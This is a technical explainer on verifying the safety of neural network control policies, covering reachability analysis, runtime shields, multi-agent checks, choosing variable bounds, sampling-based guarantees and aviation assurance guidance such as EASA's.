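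DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2020, replaces the grid with a neural network. Training penalises the network for violating the equation at randomly sampled states. Memory use then depends on the size of the network, which makes it practical to analyse systems with many more variables.

A learned value function of this kind is not a proof, because it may be wrong between the samples. A million samples are as dense as a grid with 1,000 points per axis in two dimensions, but with only about three per axis in 12 dimensions. To prove safety with the learned function, a verifier would have to show that every state with a positive value is safe and leads only to states with positive values. These states would then form an inductive invariant, however the function was trained, but this check again has to cover the whole state space.

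### Deriving the invariant by hand

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derive the invariant by mathematical reasoning instead of searching for a certificate numerically. They check the proof with a theorem prover and use a neural network verifier only for single decisions.

They explain the method with a simplified car at position p, which must stay above zero. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every t seconds. If p is positive now and

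p + tv > 0,

then p stays positive until the next decision, when the same argument applies again. This proves safety for unlimited time for any controller that respects the inequality. To show that a trained network respects it, a verifier only has to check one decision over all positive values of p.

Their full model has two cars in a single highway lane, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration. They proved that the controlled car never collides if each of its decisions meets a condition they derived. The proof treats quantities such as the speed limit, reaction time and braking power as symbols, so it holds for all permitted values without adding dimensions to a grid.

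They then checked two networks trained by reinforcement learning and found unsafe decisions in both. A monitor can make such a network safe by replacing any action that breaks the condition with one that meets it. The unlimited-time proof then covers the network and monitor together, provided real cars behave as the model assumes.

The training simulator did not fully match the written specification of the driving task, and Prebet and colleagues found many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the simulator. The proof covers only cars ahead or behind in the same lane, so a policy that changes lanes would need a new model and a new invariant.

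## How do the number and kind of actions matter?

For a single decision, extra actions add far less work than extra inputs. Suppose a ReLU policy gives each of m actions a score and takes the highest. To prove that it never chooses action j in a box X, a verifier searches for a state x in X where

yⱼ(x) ≥ yᵢ(x) for every other action i.

To check whether a policy with m actions ever chooses action j, a verifier can run one search for a state where j scores higher than each of the other m − 1 actions. Proving that the policy always chooses j takes m − 1 separate comparisons. Extra actions create no new linear regions, because the network's last layer, which produces the scores, is linear. Each extra action only adds one condition to the search's linear programme for each region.

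Increasing the number of actions from five to ten raises the number of comparisons from four to nine, whereas the same increase in inputs raises the size of a grid with ten cells per variable from 100,000 cells to ten billion. The hardness results that Froese and colleagues proved also hold even with only one output.

Linear growth can still require a lot of computation if the list of actions is very long, as it is for a policy whose actions are pieces of text. The list also becomes long when designers discretize several controls at once. For example, seven motors with ten settings each give ten million possible actions.

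### How actions multiply over time

Actions matter much more once a verifier follows the policy over many steps. CartPole's starting box includes states where the pole leans slightly left and others where it leans slightly right, so a sensible policy pushes left from some states and right from others. The verifier has to follow both pushes, which gives two sets of states after one step. If the policy also chooses different actions within each of those sets, there are four sets after two steps.

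With m actions and n steps, there can be up to mⁿ action sequences. Five actions over ten steps give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. CartPole's two actions over 500 steps give about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

The actual number is often much lower, because a set branches only if it crosses a boundary between actions. A deterministic policy that starts from one exactly known state follows a single sequence. If a set does cross a boundary and the verifier applies both pushes to the whole set instead of splitting it there, it includes pushes that the policy would never make from some of those states, and may report falls that cannot happen.

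Merging sets limits the growth in their number. The procedure in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) stores each set of states with its current command and caps the number of these pairs. When the number exceeds the cap, the procedure replaces two sets that share a command with one set that contains both. It never merges sets with different commands, so the cap cannot be lower than the number of commands. With five commands and a cap of 100, the procedure computes at most 500 new sets per step, or 5,000 over ten steps.

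However, a merged set includes states that were in neither original, and the proof fails if any of them are unsafe. Suppose one box spans 0 to 1 along every axis and another spans 3 to 4. The smallest box around both spans 0 to 4. In two dimensions, its area is eight times the combined area of the originals. In 12 dimensions, its volume is about 8 million times their combined volume.

Discrete actions also enlarge the state space if the state includes the previous action, as in ACAS Xu, where the actions are advisories. The aircraft system in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes the previous advisory so that its designers can penalise sudden reversals. It has nine advisories, so a verifier must cover nine copies of the continuous state space. Including the last two advisories would increase this to 81 copies.

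Rounding the state to a grid avoids some of the branching, because every state in a cell then gets the same action. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) used this approximation to analyse the collision-avoidance networks in a closed loop, working backwards from collisions. The analysis found the system unsafe even though it assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advisories instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Most earlier work had checked only single decisions of these networks.

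### Policies that choose at random

A random policy gives each action a probability. It usually computes these from the scores with the softmax function,

pⱼ = e^(yⱼ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₘ)),

which is never exactly zero. Every action is therefore possible in every state, however unlikely. To prove such a policy completely safe, a verifier would have to show that no sequence of actions leads to a failure, in which case any other policy would be safe too. A more useful goal is to bound the probability of failure.

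Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute such a bound for environments that are themselves deterministic. Let Pₙ(s) be the probability of failing within n steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure. Otherwise P₀(s) = 0, and

Pₙ(s) = the sum over all actions a of π(a|s) × Pₙ₋₁(T(s, a)).

There are infinitely many states, so Bacci and Parker group them into regions and build an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities. Suppose that across one region the policy pushes left with probability 0.1 to 0.3. If the probability of failure is at most 0.5 after a left push and 0.01 after a right push, the worst case is

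0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.157.

Repeating this calculation backwards from the horizon gives an upper bound for every starting state.

Finding the ranges takes two mixed-integer programmes per action, one for its lowest score in the region and one for its highest. An action's probability is largest when its own score is highest and all the others are lowest. The paper's formula uses one minus each other action's lowest score instead of the lowest score itself. This is probably a misprint, because the formula would give an upper bound of 27 per cent for each of two actions that always score 0, when the true probability is 50 per cent.

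The method splits a region if the probability range for any action is too wide. The regions are template polyhedra, shapes whose flat sides may face only in directions from a fixed list. Rectangles, the simplest kind, have 2n sides in n dimensions. Octagons add diagonal sides for every pair of variables, so they fit more closely but have up to 2n² sides. With 12 variables, that is up to 288 sides instead of 24.

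Bacci and Parker tested three tasks with a three-hour time limit. The horizons in the table are typically the longest they could check.

| Task | State variables | Actions | Steps | Time | Lowest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow range of starting speeds | 2 | 2 | 20 | 1–2 minutes | 0 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starting speeds | 2 | 2 | 20 | 30–111 minutes | 0 |
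| Cruise control | 4 | 2 | 7 | 29–176 minutes | 3.1% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 6 | 69–71 minutes | 5.7% |

The number of possible action sequences does not explain these times. The bouncing ball has about a million sequences and the pendulum only 729, but the pendulum's dynamics are highly nonlinear. Widening the range of the ball's starting speeds by a factor of 20 raised the ball's verification time from one or two minutes to at least half an hour.

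Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so a bound of exactly 0 for the ball would mean that no sequence of actions could make it stop bouncing within 20 steps. The result would then provide little information about the policy. The other bounds may be well above the true probabilities of failure.

Merging greatly changed some bounds. For the ball with the wide range of speeds, rectangles gave a bound of 0.6 per cent in 91 minutes. When the method also merged regions that lay inside ones it had already visited, the time fell to 30 minutes but the bound rose to 63 per cent. On the pendulum, merging did not change the bound.

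### Continuous actions

A policy that outputs continuous values doesn't need a long list of discrete actions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes three small systems with 168 to 792 discrete actions and a quadrotor that would have needed 5,000. With 5,000 actions, a learning algorithm that scores each action separately would have had less than half a sample per action, so the quadrotor experiment used continuous actions.

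In many physical systems, each control variable adds one term to the dynamics. With q control variables, the state changes at the rate

f(s) + b₁(s)u₁ + b₂(s)u₂ + … + b_q(s)u_q,

where uᵢ is the value of control i and bᵢ(s) describes its effect. If a verifier knows only the range of each control, a zonotope of next states gains one direction per control, so its size grows linearly with q. As with discretized controls, the growth is exponential if the verifier has to split the control ranges. A tool that keeps the relationship between state and action may not need to split them, because the state determines every control.

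Real motors have limits, so policies usually restrict their outputs. Clipping an output to the range −1 to 1 takes only two more ReLUs, since

clip(u) = ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1.

Clipping an action to the range from −1 to 1 is a piecewise linear operation, so an exact verifier for ReLU networks can handle it without approximation. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that stays within the same range, is also common. It is not piecewise linear, so verifiers usually enclose it between simpler functions. Both functions limit the verifier's error, because the computed action stays within the range however loose the bounds on earlier layers are. The proof still depends on the real motors having the same limits.

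Many algorithms train a policy that draws each control value from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This distribution has no upper or lower limit, so any range of unsafe values has a positive probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) requires a safe policy to have zero probability density on every unsafe action. A Gaussian policy cannot meet this requirement if any range of control values is unsafe.

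Even a tiny probability of an unsafe action matters over a long period. Suppose a control is unsafe above 1 and the policy draws its value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The chance of an unsafe value is about 1 in 3.5 million per step. At 50 steps a second, the chance of at least one in a day is about 71 per cent. With seven such controls, the policy would produce almost nine unsafe values a day on average.

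Clipping or tanh keeps actions within the motor's limits, but actions within those limits can still be unsafe. One solution is to use the mean action after training instead of sampling an action at random, which makes the policy deterministic. Another is to check each action before the system carries it out.

### Correcting actions at run time

The monitor that Prebet and colleagues describe for highway driving is a shield, a program that checks a policy's actions and prevents unsafe ones. An action is safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and has a safe action available. For example, an action that keeps a car from hitting a wall now is unsafe if it leaves the car going too fast to stop in time. If the system starts in a state with a safe action, we can prove by induction, as for an invariant, that it can stay safe.

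Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide these methods into three groups:

- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, often from a simple backup controller. With a backup, the work per step does not depend on the number of actions.
- *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. For a discrete list, it checks every action, so the work grows linearly with the length of the list.
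- *Projection* changes an unsafe continuous action to the nearest safe one. This takes polynomial time if the task is a quadratic programme, which means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints.

Projection is especially cheap with a single linear constraint. If an action u must satisfy a·u ≥ c, the nearest safe action is

u + a × max(0, c − a·u) / ‖a‖².

If two controls are both set to 1 but their sum may not exceed 1, projection lowers each to 0.5. The formula uses only a few sums over the controls, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of controls.

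*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a softer version that adds σ²/λ to the denominator, where σ measures the uncertainty of a learned safety estimate and λ is the penalty for breaking the constraint. If the added term is 2, each control falls only to 0.75 and their sum is still 1.5. This version allows larger violations when the safety estimate is less certain, so it does not guarantee safety.

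When there are several constraints, the number of state variables can matter more than the number of controls. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) represents both the safe states and the possible next states as zonotopes. An action is safe if the zonotope of next states fits inside the zonotope of safe states. Testing this exactly is computationally hard in general, so the paper uses a stricter linear test that may reject some safe actions. If the safe set has 24 directions and the next-state set has 12, the test adds 312 variables, whereas a quadrotor's controls add only three or four.

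Masking is harder for continuous actions. The method that Krasowski and colleagues tested shrinks the range of actions to a box with the same centre, which can fit poorly when controls share a limit. Suppose the absolute values of q controls may add up to at most 1. The largest box inside this safe set keeps each control between -1/q and 1/q, and it contains a fraction q!/q^q of the safe actions. That is half of them for two controls, 1.5 per cent for six and 0.6 per cent for seven.

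Walter and colleagues use a more flexible method called ray masking, which moves both safe and unsafe actions towards the centre of the safe set. If the safe set is known in advance, each correction requires solving one linear programme. If the shield has to derive the set from the safe states, it must solve another optimisation problem to find a centre.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three groups on a pendulum and on a quadrotor with six state variables and two controls. None of the shielded policies broke a safety rule, while unshielded ones still did so after training had converged. Replacement earned the highest reward on average. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution. It also tended to put actions on the edge of the safe set, which often left few safe actions at the next step.

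A shield still requires a set of safe states, and the difficulty of computing that set depends on the number of state variables in the same way as for other proofs that cover unlimited time. Krasowski and colleagues describe Hamilton-Jacobi methods as infeasible beyond four state variables. In their experiments, they converted the safe set into a list of linear constraints, a step they say takes too much computation for systems with more variables.

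The backup controller may also fail to carry over to a more complex system. *Learning When to Act* reused its backup design on the quadrotor but lost the guarantee, because the shortest interval between commands was 0.04 seconds and the backup stays stable only up to about 0.037 seconds. The experiment could therefore test only whether the policy had learned to stay safe in training.

### Several agents

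If several agents act at once, the number of joint actions is the product of the number of actions each agent has. Five agents with five actions each have 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions, so a mask for the whole team would need 3,125 checks per step. Ten steps allow about 9 × 10³⁴ sequences of joint actions. Continuous controls are added rather than multiplied, so five robot arms with seven motors each have 35 controls.

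Agents can be checked separately if the team's requirement is just that each agent follows its own rule. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) defines safety this way for agents that act only on local information. The team violates the requirement if at least one agent can break its rule. Five agents therefore need five separate checks, which can run in parallel.

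Marzari and Marchesini also estimate how often violations occur and report the figure for the worst agent, which can understate the risk to the team. If each of five agents breaks its rule 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one does so 4.9 per cent of the time.

Separate checks are not enough if safety depends on a combination of actions. Two robots may each be allowed to enter an empty doorway but collide if both enter together, and no check of one robot alone can detect this. Marzari and colleagues say that determining when individual checks guarantee a team's safety is an open problem.

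A limit shared by several actions can sometimes be replaced with a stricter limit on each one. If five machines share a power supply of 10 kilowatts, limiting each to 2 kilowatts guarantees that they never overload it. The verifier can then check each machine separately, but it will reject a combination in which one machine uses 4 kilowatts and the others use 1 each, even though the total is 8. The individual limits allow 3.8 per cent of the safe combinations.

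A proof over many steps must also account for how the agents affect one another. One car's next situation depends on what the cars around it do, so the verifier must either model all of them together or assume limits on the others' behaviour. Modelling five cars together, with four state variables each, means tracking sets of states in 20 dimensions. If the verifier assumes limits instead, each proof covers only one car and its surroundings, but the proofs hold only if every car stays within the limits the others assume.

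## What if the bounds of the variables are not known?

A proof about a policy holds only inside the region that the verifier assumed. For CartPole, the environment supplies only part of that region. Gymnasium's documentation gives these ranges:

| Variable | Range of the observation | Episode ends outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −4.8 to 4.8 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| Cart velocity | −∞ to ∞ | no limit |
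| Pole angle | about −24° to 24° | −12° to 12° |
| Pole angular velocity | −∞ to ∞ | no limit |

Anyone who wants to verify a CartPole policy over its whole state space must therefore choose limits for both velocities. In a similar task, Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, all four observations run from −∞ to ∞.

A tool that follows the policy from its starting states can avoid choosing bounds, because all four variables start between −0.05 and 0.05 and the tool computes the later ranges itself. Step-wise checks and certificates don't have these starting ranges, so their bounds must come from somewhere else.

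### Which methods need finite bounds?

Interval propagation quickly stops being useful when bounds are unknown, because a single unbounded input can make the output range infinite, however narrow the other ranges are. For example, if the cart's velocity v can take any value, a neuron that computes 2v + 1 ranges from −∞ to ∞, and from 0 to ∞ after the ReLU. If the next layer subtracts one such neuron from another, the computed range is again −∞ to ∞.

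Linear relaxation places each unstable ReLU below the line

u(y − l)/(u − l),

which has slope u/(u − l). If only the upper limit u is infinite, the line becomes y − l, which is still valid. If only the lower limit l is infinite, it becomes the constant u. If both are infinite, no line works. It would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above the ReLU for large positive y, and a slope of at most 0 to stay above it for large negative y.

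Mixed-integer programmes use l and u as coefficients, so both must be finite numbers. Engineers sometimes insert a large constant, such as a million, when they do not know the bounds. If a neuron's value can exceed a million, the programme leaves out those cases without warning. Large constants also cause rounding problems. Many solvers accept a value within about a millionth of a whole number, so they may treat a = 0.000001 as 0. With u = 1,000,000, the constraint z ≤ ua then lets the ReLU output anything up to 1 when it should output 0. A solver that splits each ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases does not need such a constant.

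Building a grid requires a range for each variable. Tian and colleagues divide the range between a lower limit L and an upper limit U into (U − L)/w intervals of width w. An infinite range would produce infinitely many cells, and each cell needs its own linear rule.

### What can exact methods decide without bounds?

A ReLU network divides even an unbounded input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each one. Some regions extend to infinity, so solving a linear programme either gives the largest output in a region or shows that the output grows without limit.

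Froese and colleagues use this to prove that listing the regions can answer some questions about the whole input space, such as whether the output is ever positive. The worst-case running time is the same as for a bounded region. Exact methods can therefore still work in some cases where relaxations fail for lack of bounds.

A simple test can show that a policy uses both actions as a single unbounded input varies. In CartPole, for example, we can fix every variable except the cart's velocity, v, and consider the score for "left" minus the score for "right". At very high speeds the biases and the fixed inputs hardly matter, so we can set them to zero and evaluate the network at v = 1 and v = −1. If the two differences have opposite signs, the true difference takes every real value as v varies, so the policy pushes left at some velocities and right at others.

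Replacing the infinite limits with very large finite ones is impractical. For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues show that a finite box can reach every linear region. But for four inputs and a network that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the limit in their proof has more than 900,000 digits.

Exact answers over an infinite range may also be of little use, because a solver can return valid counterexamples for the network in states the system would never reach. For example, it might find that a CartPole policy pushes the wrong way when the cart moves at a million units per second.

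### Where can the bounds come from?

**Physical limits** bound the true state, so they can support both step-wise and closed-loop proofs. For example, suppose a cart starts at rest and its acceleration never exceeds 10 units per second squared. At any moment when it is moving, consider the last time it stood still. Since then it has moved in one direction, by at most the 4.8 units between the ends of the track, so its speed is at most

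√(2 × 10 × 4.8) ≈ 9.8.

This bound holds for an episode of any length, but it depends on the assumed limit on acceleration. In CartPole, the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle, and the swinging pole also pulls on the cart, so a full derivation would have to bound both velocities together.

**Sensor ranges** bound what the policy receives, which may differ from the true state. If a speed sensor reads only from −5 to 5, it gives the same reading at a speed of 5 as at 50. A step-wise proof over that range covers every possible reading, but a closed-loop proof also needs bounds on the cart's true speed.

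**Clipping inside the policy** has the same limitation. The policy can restrict the velocity reading to between −5 and 5 before passing it to the network, but this does not slow the cart down. The verifier must also treat the clipping as one operation with a known output range. If it instead applies intervals to the two ReLUs in

ReLU(v + 5) − ReLU(v − 5) − 5,

each ReLU has an infinite upper limit and the result again ranges from −∞ to ∞.

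**A proved invariant set** bounds the true state indefinitely, as long as the model of the environment is accurate. A box of positions and velocities is often not invariant. If a cart is at the end of its track and moving outwards at full speed, no policy can keep it inside the box. The set usually has to exclude such corners, as the level sets of Lyapunov functions do. The smallest box around the invariant set then gives bounds for each variable.

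### Using ranges seen in data

If none of these sources is available, engineers can run the policy and record the range of each variable. Scenario optimisation, a branch of statistics and control theory, shows how many samples this takes. Suppose we draw N independent samples and take the smallest box that contains them all. Then

N ≥ (2/e)(ln(1/b) + 2d)

is enough to guarantee, with confidence 1 − b, that a new sample falls outside the box with probability at most e. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls this the violation probability. The term 2d appears because the box has a lower and an upper limit for each of the d variables.

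*Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) uses a simpler argument that needs more samples. Just inside each of the 2d faces of the full range, mark off a strip with probability e/(2d). If every strip contains at least one sample, the box around the samples misses a total probability of at most e. A given strip stays empty after N samples with probability (1 − e/(2d))^N, so

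N ≥ (2d/e) ln(2d/b)

samples are enough. The table uses e = 0.01 and b = 10⁻⁶.

| Variables | Samples, scenario optimisation | Samples, strip argument |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 4,400 | about 12,700 |
| 12 | about 7,600 | about 40,800 |
| 24 | about 12,400 | about 84,900 |

Both numbers grow far more slowly than the size of a grid, but the guarantee depends on how engineers collect the samples. States from consecutive steps are nearly identical, so 500 steps from one CartPole episode do not count as 500 independent samples. One solution is to treat each episode as a single sample and draw the box around all the states in the sampled episodes. The scenario formula still applies, and the guarantee is then that at most 1 per cent of new episodes will leave the box.

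The new episodes must also come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) assigns probability distributions to the starting states and disturbances before drawing any samples. Even if those distributions stay the same, changing the policy changes the distribution of later states. If engineers retrain a policy after a failed proof, they need new samples, because the new policy may drive the cart faster than the old one.

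A low probability of leaving the box also does not limit how far outside it the system can go. A gust that occurs in one episode in a thousand could push a cart to ten times its usual speed, and 4,400 episodes may include only a few such gusts and miss the strongest ones.

Finding the actual shape of the set of reachable states, rather than a box that holds most of the probability, takes far more data. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that for some systems the number of independent samples must grow roughly as

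(e^(LT)/r)ⁿ,

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, n is the number of state variables, T is the length of time, r is the permitted error in distance, and L limits how quickly neighbouring paths can separate. Suppose the permitted error is a twentieth of the starting set's radius, the confidence is 99 per cent and the time is very short. Their lower bound is then about 20,000 samples for four variables and 2 × 10¹² for 12. If e^(LT) is 2, so that neighbouring paths may end up twice as far apart, these numbers rise by factors of 16 and 4,096.

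### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

Small errors in each range add up quickly when there are many variables. In the last column of the table, each range contains its variable 99 per cent of the time, and the variables are independent.

| Variables | Increase in volume if every range doubles | Volume left if every range shrinks by 10% | Chance that all variables are in range |
|---|---|---|---|
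| 4 | 16 times | 66% | 96% |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 28% | 89% |
| 24 | 17 million times | 8% | 79% |

If the ranges are too wide, the verifier has more space to cover. More ReLUs become unstable, so the bounds it computes become looser. It may also find counterexamples in states the system cannot reach. Any proof that succeeds is still valid, but verification takes more computation and more proof attempts fail.

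Ranges that are too narrow are more dangerous than ranges that are too wide, because the proof may succeed and look complete even though the system visits states it doesn't cover. One sensible approach is to start with narrow ranges and widen them until the proof fails or takes too long. Engineers can then compare the widest ranges for which the proof succeeded with the states they expect in operation.

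Assuming a wide range for an actuator is not always cautious. A proof that a car can stop in time relies on a minimum braking force, so assuming that the brakes are stronger than they are makes unsafe states look safe. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues treats braking power as a symbol, so engineers can fill in a measured value later, as long as it meets the proof's conditions.

A motor may also deliver less than the policy commands, for example when its battery is low. If it delivers between 60 and 100 per cent of each command, the verifier can model the action as gu, where u is the command and g is an unknown number between 0.6 and 1. This adds one uncertain quantity per motor, or seven for a robot arm with seven motors.

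### Disturbances and variables outside the model

Some disturbances have no upper limit. If an engineer models wind as a Gaussian random variable, a gust will eventually exceed any finite limit. The verifier can still prove safety for all gusts up to a chosen limit and add the probability of a stronger gust to the bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose the policy acts 50 times a second and each step has an independent gust. If the limit is six standard deviations from the mean, the chance that a gust exceeds it at least once in a day is about 0.9 per cent. With 12 independent disturbances, the chance rises to about 10 per cent. Although the proof is sound within the limits, the guarantee for a day of operation is therefore only probabilistic.

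Leaving a variable out of the model is even riskier than choosing a narrow range for it, because it amounts to fixing the variable at one value. Ivanov and colleagues tested a racing car whose controller Verisig had proved safe, but the car crashed because the model had no variable for reflections from the walls. Better bounds on the car's position or speed would not have helped.

Cameras make it especially hard to list every relevant variable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* mentions brightness, contrast and blur from vibration as variables that a developer may need to add. It also states that no one can list every possible background in an image.

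### Monitoring the bounds during operation

A program can check at every step whether each variable is still within its assumed range. This takes only two comparisons per variable, or 24 for a system with 12 variables. If a variable leaves its range, the program can hand control to a backup controller or a person.

The alarm must come early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the proof covers cart speeds up to 5, and the speed can change by 0.2 per step. An alarm at 4.8 gives at least one step's warning, but a backup that needs ten steps to slow the cart may require an alarm at 3. The monitor should also check the sensor reading before the policy clips it, since a clipped reading never leaves its range.

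Range checks cannot detect a change in an unmeasured variable. A monitor can sometimes detect the effects of such a change by predicting the set of possible next states and checking whether the measured state falls inside it. If the measured state falls outside, at least one assumption is wrong, although the check may not identify which one.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a test of monitors on a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation did not suit the limitations of the physical hardware.

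Another project they describe involves an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers only partly knew the dynamics of the environment, which included disturbances such as ocean currents. To account for this uncertainty, they used online reachability, which computes reachable sets while the vehicle operates. This can allow tighter bounds than a proof made in advance for the strongest current the vehicle might meet.

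### What assurance frameworks require

An assurance framework sets out the evidence that developers need to argue that a system is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents one for reinforcement learning called AMLAS-RL. It requires developers to describe the operating environment at the start and to plan how training and testing will cover it, but does not explicitly require a numerical range for every variable. If the environment proves too broad for the developers to ensure safety, they return to an earlier stage.

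Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range-sensor readings and two wheel speeds, each between −1 and 1. It must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. With random starting positions, it succeeded in 60.8 per cent of tests and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. When it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle, it succeeded in 57.6 per cent and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones.

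Chance could explain the difference in success rates, since there were only 500 and 250 tests. But the increase in time spent in unsafe zones shows that an average over a wide range of situations can hide worse results in part of that range.

EASA's guidance is more specific about ranges. It requires developers to define the parameters of the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a machine-learning component is meant to work. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Experts are expected to review the parameters, their ranges and these dependencies. Developers must also plan to monitor the domain in operation and detect unfamiliar inputs.

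Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) likewise use parameters to define operating domains for aircraft, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios. A list of parameters with ranges is closer to the box of variable bounds that a verifier needs.

EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight, but not yet policies that act without supervision. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

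One way to check that test data cover the operating domain, according to EASA, is to divide the domain into small boxes and count the data points in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied this idea to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They started with the following ranges:

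| Variable | Range | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible advisories | 9 |

These divisions produce about 55 million boxes. The team had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier work, which could cover at most 3.6 per cent of the boxes. The ranges differ slightly from those in the original VerticalCAS work because the team's earlier studies used other scenarios.

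Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. For example, two aircraft within these speed limits can close a vertical gap of at most 533 feet in five seconds, so a gap of 1,500 feet is not dangerous with five seconds left. They report that these constraints reduced the space to be checked by about 60 per cent without removing any safety-relevant combination. This saving is useful, but adding a variable with 32 divisions would multiply the number of boxes by 32.

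Their method counts a box as covered once one state in it has been tested. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct behaviour, because the policy could still fail elsewhere in the box. A verifier could instead use the box as its input region and check every state in it. This would not necessarily take 55 million queries, because one query can cover many neighbouring boxes, as with the broad ranges in the ACAS Xu properties.

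## What can sampling show when proof is out of reach?

Suppose a policy breaks its safety rule in at least a fraction e of situations. A randomly drawn situation is then safe with probability at most 1 − e, so N independent draws are all safe with probability at most

(1 − e)^N.

If N is large enough to push this below b, and every sample turns out safe, we can state with confidence 1 − b that the violation rate is below e. Solving for N gives

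N ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 − e) ≈ ln(1/b) / e.

For e = 0.001 and b = 10⁻⁶, about 13,800 samples are enough. Each sample counts only as safe or unsafe, so the number of variables does not appear in the formula, and a policy with four inputs needs as many samples as one with 150,528.

The confidence describes how reliable the test is. If engineers ran it on a million policies that each fail in 0.1 per cent of situations, about one would pass. Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9999 per cent only triples N, but testing for a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many samples.

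The formula also assumes that no sample fails. If some do, engineers can still estimate the violation rate, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to get within e of the true value:

N ≥ ln(2/b) / (2e²).

For the same e and b, that is about 7.3 million.

### A low failure rate can hide a large region

Suppose a policy fails whenever each of d variables lies within a particular tenth of its range. A uniformly drawn sample lands in that region with probability 10⁻ᵈ. The table shows how likely the test above is to miss the region, and how many samples are needed to find it with 99.9999 per cent confidence.

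| Variables | Chance per sample | Chance that 13,800 samples miss | Samples needed | Time at 1 microsecond each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | about 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1,400 | 1.4 ms |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 25% | 138,000 | 0.14 s |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 98.6% | 13.8 million | 14 s |
| 12 | 10⁻¹² | 99.999999% | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 160 days |

A region that fills 0.1 per cent of the space can span 18 per cent of each variable's range in four dimensions and 56 per cent in 12 dimensions. In 12 dimensions, a policy could therefore pass the test even though it fails in a region that spans more than half of every variable's range.

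An adversary who can choose the inputs does not have to find a small region where the policy fails by chance. The policy may also steer the system into that region. Suppose 12 state variables start between −1 and 1, and the policy halves each of them at every step. A state sampled uniformly from the starting range has a one in a trillion chance of having all 12 variables between −0.1 and 0.1, but every run is in that region after four steps. If the policy fails there, uniform sampling will almost certainly miss the failure even though it occurs in every run.

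Engineers can sample whole runs of the policy instead of isolated states. The resulting guarantee covers the situations that the policy encounters, as long as the starting states and disturbances come from the same distribution as in operation.

### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

A violation rate does not show where the violations are, and a counterexample shows only one of them. A map of all unsafe inputs would be more useful, because engineers could retrain the policy in those regions or build a shield that avoids them. The task is to find the whole set

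{ x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y }.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, once rounding has made their number finite. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where each solution is quick to check. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. The proof uses the construction from *Reluplex*, which turns a logical formula into a network so that each solution of the formula matches exactly one unsafe input. An exact map of the unsafe inputs is at least as hard to find, because anyone who has the map can add up its contents to get the count.

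The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe input and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. For small networks with two inputs, this took three to four hours. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within a day.

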